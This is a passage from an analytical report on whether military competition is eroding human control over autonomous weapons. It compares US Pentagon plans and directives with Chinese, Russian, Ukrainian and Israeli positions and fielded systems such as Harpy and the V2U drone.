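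The published plans deal mainly with money, equipment and training, although the name suggests centralised control over autonomous weapons. None transfers the permission to fire, and some move decisions to lower levels of command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the preparatory project, promise regional commanders more freedom to choose their own mix of systems.

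West and Strasiser also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to expand. This partly supports Horowitz's view, because it shows that some officials want proof that a weapon works. But a force that tests weapons in combat will discover some of their faults there, and such tests measure whether a drone hits the enemy more readily than whether it avoids civilians.

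Vincent obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". According to National Law Review, the president can create such a command on his own if he notifies Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchases may need a new law.

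The army's plans come closest to a change in equipment. Under guidance dated 1 October, it must speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery or missiles, by the 2028 fiscal year. The public summary does not specify whether these would choose their own targets or only drive, load and aim themselves.

The Pentagon is already speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a new memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within ten days, according to a release reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Anyone who refuses a request must record the reason and send it to a task force, which gives officials with doubts about a weapon a new incentive to approve it. The memorandum does not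 change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

### The directive in December

Three months after the September deadline, the Pentagon had not published an updated version of Directive 3000.09. It may have finished one and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The latest public version is still the one from 2023, which sets out two rounds of senior review.

So far, the American evidence for the erosion claim comes mostly from policy statements. The doctrine and the memorandum both favour more autonomy and cite rivals as a reason, as Work's remark would suggest. Permissions have changed slightly, through faster approvals and the rule against suppliers' vetoes. No published order lets a weapon fire on its own where a person previously had to approve the shot, and no public evidence shows that the United States fielded a new weapon of that kind in 2026.

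That gap between words and weapons is what Horowitz would predict, but it does not prove him right. Large bureaucracies are slow even when they are not cautious, and the army's target fiscal year does not begin until October 2027. A list of weapons that the senior reviewers had rejected as unreliable would be much better evidence for him, but the Pentagon doesn't publish one.

### What China declares and what its officers write

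China's declared position sounds stricter than the American one, but it defines unacceptable weapons very narrowly. In 2018 its delegation in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper describes an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that may exceed human expectations. Hardly any general would want a weapon that met all five conditions. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

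The position therefore allows almost everything Chinese military writers recommend. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes a programme of "intelligentisation", meant to move the armed forces from warfare based on information networks to warfare driven by AI and automation. In 2022 Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Chinese analysts want AI to speed up every step of a decision, from observing the enemy to acting, and some hope it will let China overtake the United States.

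An army can follow this advice without breaking China's promise, but the promise becomes harder to keep. If the army's advantage is deciding faster than the enemy, a person who can suspend a weapon at any time will often act too late. According to Yuan, Chinese writers warn that AI could destabilise a crisis by shortening decision times and producing faulty assessments, and that neither side could reliably predict what the other's AI would do. They also fear that an attacker could manipulate an AI system through its networks, which might lead to pre-emptive nuclear use.

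Yuan also reports that Chinese analysts expect American military AI to threaten China's nuclear forces and drive an arms race. Each government or its experts cite the other's progress, and both have only partial knowledge of it. This is good evidence that the competition Altmann and Sauer describe exists in official thinking, but weaker evidence of what either side has fielded. Yuan mentions support vehicles, robot dogs that run on software from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and uncrewed land, air and underwater craft, but does not say which of them, if any, select targets without a person.

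China's diplomacy has not matched its support for a ban either. In 2023 Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed China, along with the United States, Russia, Israel and others, among the countries that had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Russia, Ukraine and Israel

Russia has made few commitments on human control that it could break. It accepts in general terms that people should control weapons, but has argued in Geneva that each state should decide how. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that a captured Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If so, Russia has fielded a weapon that does more than steer itself to a target a pilot has chosen. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and even if the drone has this capability, its crews may not use it.

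Ukraine has moved towards autonomous weapons while supporting international limits on them. It developed terminal guidance because jamming cut the links between its pilots and their drones, and it would face that problem even if Russia had no autonomous weapons. In autumn 2026, C4ISRNET reported in a headline that a former Ukrainian defence minister had launched a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots. This suggests that support for a treaty has not stopped influential Ukrainians from pursuing the weapons it would restrict, although a former minister's project is not government policy.

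Israel's Harpy, a munition that hunts for radars by itself, has been in service since around the 1990s, and Israel has sold it abroad. Israel gave up control over targeting in this case before the present race in AI, so the race can't explain that decision. Military caution didn't prevent it either, probably because radars give off a signal that a simple seeker can recognise and seldom have civilians beside them.

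Horowitz expects armed forces to accept autonomy sooner against ships, aircraft or radars in such uncluttered settings than against individual people, whom software would have to sort into combatants and civilians. The fielded weapons that outsiders know most about, such as Harpy and the Phalanx, fit that pattern. If an army let a weapon pick its own human targets in a town, competition would have overcome a good deal of caution. No government has publicly acknowledged doing this, but the forces most likely to try it first are fighting wars in which outsiders can rarely inspect the software.
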